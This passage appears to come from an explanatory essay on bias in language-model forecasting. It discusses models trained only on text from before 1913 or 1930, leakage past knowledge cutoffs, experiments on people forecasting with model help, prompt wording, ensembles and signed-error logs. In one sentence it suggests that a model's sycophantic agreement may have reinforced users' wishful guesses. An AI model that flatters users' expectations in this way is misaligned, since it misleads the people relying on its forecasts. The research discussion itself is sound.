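The posts should make up a realistic share of the new text and be mixed with ordinary pages, unlike the state media in Waight and colleagues' experiment. Researchers should also repeat each training run with the text in a different order. With only one pair of copies, a chance difference between the two runs could look like an effect of the posts, even if the copies answer thousands of questions.

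### Models whose text stops in 1913 or 1930

Researchers could also get many questions with known results by using models trained only on old text. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a paper about a Polish model of this kind, lists several families. ChronoGPT has a version for each year from 1999 to 2024, trained only on text available by that year. Ranke-4B has versions with cutoffs between 1913 and 1946. Researchers could ask each version about the following year's elections, which would give them far more test cases than waiting for new elections.

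The two largest recent examples cover earlier periods. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM, a 7.24-billion-parameter model, on English text from 1700 to 1913. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained a 13-billion-parameter model on text from before 1931, including newspapers and periodicals.

Talkie predicts that a second world war is unlikely, according to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*. Most people writing in the 1920s presumably hoped there would be no such war, so this could be inherited wishful thinking, but it could also be what a well-informed person without that hope would have expected in 1930. One event isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. A better test would take two models trained on text up to July 1914, one British and one German, and ask both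 about hundreds of battles, prices and elections in the following years.

Keeping later text out of such models is difficult. Levine and colleagues report that talkie can give some details of the Second World War and the postwar division of Germany, despite its cutoff. They also used Claude models in its post-training, so its chat version carries some modern influence. Luo and colleagues avoided this by building the answers for their post-training from words in pre-1913 documents. To check for leaks, they measured the probability their model assigned to descriptions of 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. It assigned lower probabilities to descriptions of events after the cutoff, whereas a modern Llama model's probabilities changed little across the centuries.

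The mix of authors is also a problem, because books from Harvard's library make up 97.7% of TypewriterLM's text and British parliamentary debates only 0.36%. Partisan newspapers would be a better source of hopes about coming events. Researchers also can't survey the writers of 1913, so they would have to judge from the text what those writers wanted, as Swamy's raters did with tweets.

### Leaked answers and linked questions

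Modern models also have leaks. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) describe several in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*. The least obvious comes from choosing questions that already have an answer. If a visitor from 2035 who knows the answer asks whether we will find alien life before 2040, the answer must be "yes", because a "no" couldn't be known until 2040. One set of resolved questions they examined included whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036.

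This kind of selection could ruin a test for wishful thinking. Suppose the set includes "Will there be a ceasefire before 2030?" and the question has closed by 2026. It can only have closed that early because the answer was "yes", so an unbiased forecast of 40% will look 60 points too low, which could be mistaken for pessimism about something people wanted. If the question were about a feared event, such as a civil war, the same low forecast would look like wishful thinking. Researchers can avoid this by keeping only questions whose deadline has passed.

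Knowledge cutoffs are also less exact than they look. GPT-4o's official cutoff was October 2023, but when Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date for a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping on 15 November. It may have guessed, since newspapers had discussed the visit in October. Still, the researchers advise leaving a gap of a few months after the cutoff or using only events after the model's release. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) follows a similar rule, testing GPT-5.5, whose cutoff was December 2025, on studies first shared in 2026 and newer models on later subsets.

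Letting a model search only old pages doesn't fully solve the problem. Websites change without updating their dates, and today's search engines rank old pages by what later became important. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and allowed only results from before December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology.

A study also needs more questions if their answers are linked. Many questions about American policy in 2025 depended on who won the 2024 election, so a model that had overrated Harris would have been wrong about all of them. The formula for states that err together applies here too. If questions come in groups of five, and errors within a group have a correlation of 0.3, the study needs almost 2,500 questions instead of 1,130. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing over several separate periods, with a new forecasting date for each, so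 that no single election or pandemic determines the study's result.

### People who forecast with a model's help

People already use models to forecast, and a model's bias matters more if its users adopt it. *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on this. In November 2023, 991 people forecast six quantities for the end of that year, such as the number of migrants reaching Europe across the Mediterranean. Each had one of three assistants: GPT-4-Turbo told to follow good forecasting practice, the same model told to be overconfident and ignore base rates (how often similar things have happened before), or an older, weaker model that refused to forecast.

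People who used the careful assistant made errors 24% smaller than people who used the third assistant, and people who used the deliberately biased one made errors 28% smaller. The difference between the first two groups, which both used GPT-4-Turbo, could easily be chance. A question about the computing power of the Bitcoin network distorted the comparison. Without it, errors were 41% smaller with the careful assistant and 29% smaller with the biased one.

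When asked directly, the biased assistant gave forecasts that were too high on all six questions, and its figure for migrants was 471% above the true one. People evidently didn't just copy its forecasts, and perhaps used it for background and rough magnitudes. The experiment doesn't show whether the assistant pushed their forecasts upward, because Schoenegger and colleagues reported the size of the errors but not their direction. It also had no group working without an assistant, and the researchers had asked the assistant for overconfidence rather than hope.

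A later experiment did find a shift toward optimism. In *Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025) showed nearly 300 managers and executives recent share prices for the chip-maker Nvidia and asked them to predict the price a month ahead. Half then consulted ChatGPT and half talked to one another. The ChatGPT users became more optimistic and more confident, and their forecasts got worse, while those who talked to colleagues became more cautious and more accurate.

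ChatGPT may have passed on investors' hopes, or it may have just assumed that a rising price would keep rising, as GPT-4o tended to do in the stock experiments. All the forecasts concerned one company, so a strong rise in its share price would have made optimistic forecasts look accurate.

How people use a model may matter as much as what it answers. In a small pilot study, Ming (2026), in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, gave teams of three real questions from Polymarket. Each person entered their own forecast, and Ming later sorted those with a model by how they had worked:

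| Forecasters | People | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 35 | 0.147 |
| Mostly adopted the model's answer | 24 | 0.104 |
| Used the model to check their own guess | 9 | 0.317 |
| Reasoned back and forth with the model | 9 | 0.038 |
| Models alone (average of four) | – | 0.055 |
| Polymarket price | – | 0.035 |

The people who checked a guess scored worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% every time. If they told the model what they expected and it agreed, sycophancy could have strengthened their own wishful thinking. But these groups were tiny and Ming didn't assign the working styles, so people with poor guesses may have been more likely to work this way.

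### Asking the question

The simplest precaution when forecasting with a model now is to ask for a probability instead of a winner. The experiments with people support this, and a chat model's prediction of a winner doesn't show how close the contest is. Nobody has shown that asking for a probability removes inherited wishful thinking.

Asking a model about both sides of a question in separate prompts and taking half the difference corrects for a tendency to give high numbers, but not for wishful thinking. Asking about neighbouring outcomes may also help. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) report in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* that the winner of one Metaculus tournament for AI systems did this. For example, if asked whether the economy would first shrink in the fall, the system would also consider summer and winter. This is only one entrant,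 and other features of the system may have contributed to its success.

Users should also keep their own hopes and forecasts out of the prompt. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, measured how much four open models could improve forecasts from markets, crowds and statistical methods. When the prompt included the outside forecast, the amount the models could improve it fell by about half. The prompts came from a computer program, not hopeful people, but the result suggests that a model's forecast is more useful when it doesn't start from the user's.

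There is no good evidence that warning a model about its optimism helps, because OptimismBench's test could not show whether the warning made the model less optimistic or just made it give lower numbers. Giving the model a base rate is more promising. For a new clothing shop, that would be the share of similar shops still open after a year. Chen and colleagues' Manifold study found that traders pushed prices toward the base rate for outside events but hardly did so for people's personal goals, where forecasts were too high. Models may therefore need a base rate most when they forecast a user's own plans.

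Giving a model more text can make its forecasts worse. *Belief Propagation in LLM World Models* (2026) reports an experiment with prediction markets on whether an army would capture particular territory. Models did better with only a chart of past prices than with the chart and English-language news. When the news raised a model's forecast of a capture, the change was in the wrong direction 64 to 72% of the time. News did not harm forecasts about diplomacy in this way. The cause may be that war reports dwell on attacks, or that reporters hope one side advances, but the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Only 3 of the 65 territorial questions ended in a "yes", so the pattern could look different in a war with more captures.

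Comparing a model's answers across languages takes little effort, and a large difference is a useful warning. Chupilkin found such differences in opinions about Ukraine. A small difference is less reassuring, because a lean picked up from English text could show up equally in every language. In *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026), models scored the power of state and society in five countries over time. The language of the prompt barely changed the results, but the models often reasoned in English whatever the language of the question.

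### Averaging models and keeping score

Averaging several forecasts is one of the best-supported ways to improve accuracy, but it works only on errors that differ. Suppose that each of *k* forecasts is the true chance, plus a lean *t* that they all share, plus an error of its own. The error of the average is then

*t* + (sum of the separate errors) / *k*.

If the forecasts share a four-point lean toward club A and their separate errors have a standard deviation of 10 points, averaging 100 forecasts reduces the separate part to about one point but leaves the lean at four. For a 50:50 match, the user sees a hundred answers that average 54%, with little uncertainty about that average.

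Running the same model many times is the extreme case, but it is still worthwhile because single runs are unstable. A plain average of the runs is hard to beat. Alur and colleagues found that a model asked to weigh the separate forecasts and choose a final number did worse than the average, because it gave too much weight to outliers. Their system instead has a supervising model look for disagreements and search for facts that might settle them.

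To reduce a shared lean, a forecaster needs models that lean in different directions. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) notes that a weaker forecaster with different errors can add more than a stronger one that repeats what the others found. It also cites evidence that discussion improves accuracy among different models but not among copies of one. In Kang's simulation of South Korea's 2025 election, for example, Qwen3 and EXAONE leaned toward opposite sides, so their average would have been off by only 2.7 points. But a forecaster would have had to know this about the two models before choosing them.

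To check for wishful thinking, a forecaster can keep a log of each forecast's topic, date, model and probability, along with which outcome the forecaster wanted and which outcome the people who write most about the subject probably wanted. Once the result is known, the forecaster records the signed error (the forecast minus the result). Errors that average positive for wanted outcomes and negative for unwanted ones would suggest wishful thinking, whereas a positive average for both would suggest a lean toward "yes".

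Small logs are easy to over-read. After ten questions on technology, the average signed error has a standard error of about 15 points. Tiwari and colleagues handled a similar problem by mixing what they had learned about each source of forecasts with what they had learned overall. With *n* past questions from a source, the source's own estimate received a weight of

*n* / (*n* + 50).

Someone could apply the same rule to a log of a model's past forecasts. If the model has been 8 points too high on ten technology questions and 2 points too high overall, the technology figure gets a weight of one-sixth and the overall figure gets five-sixths, so the correction is to subtract 3 points from its next technology forecast.

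Some evidence suggests that learning from past errors improves forecasts. On 4,974 questions, the best of Tiwari and colleagues' four models had a Brier score about 25% worse than the outside forecasts. Yet adding the models to the outside forecasts, with weights learned from earlier results, improved the score by 3.35%. The models contributed most on questions where few people had traded or forecast.

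Such corrections can only remove errors that repeat. On Manifold, a correction learned from earlier markets about people's goals improved later forecasts by only 1.5%, mainly because prices differed too little between people who would succeed and people who wouldn't. The person with the goal often knew which outcome was coming, and accounted for 38% of the eventual price movement toward the right answer.
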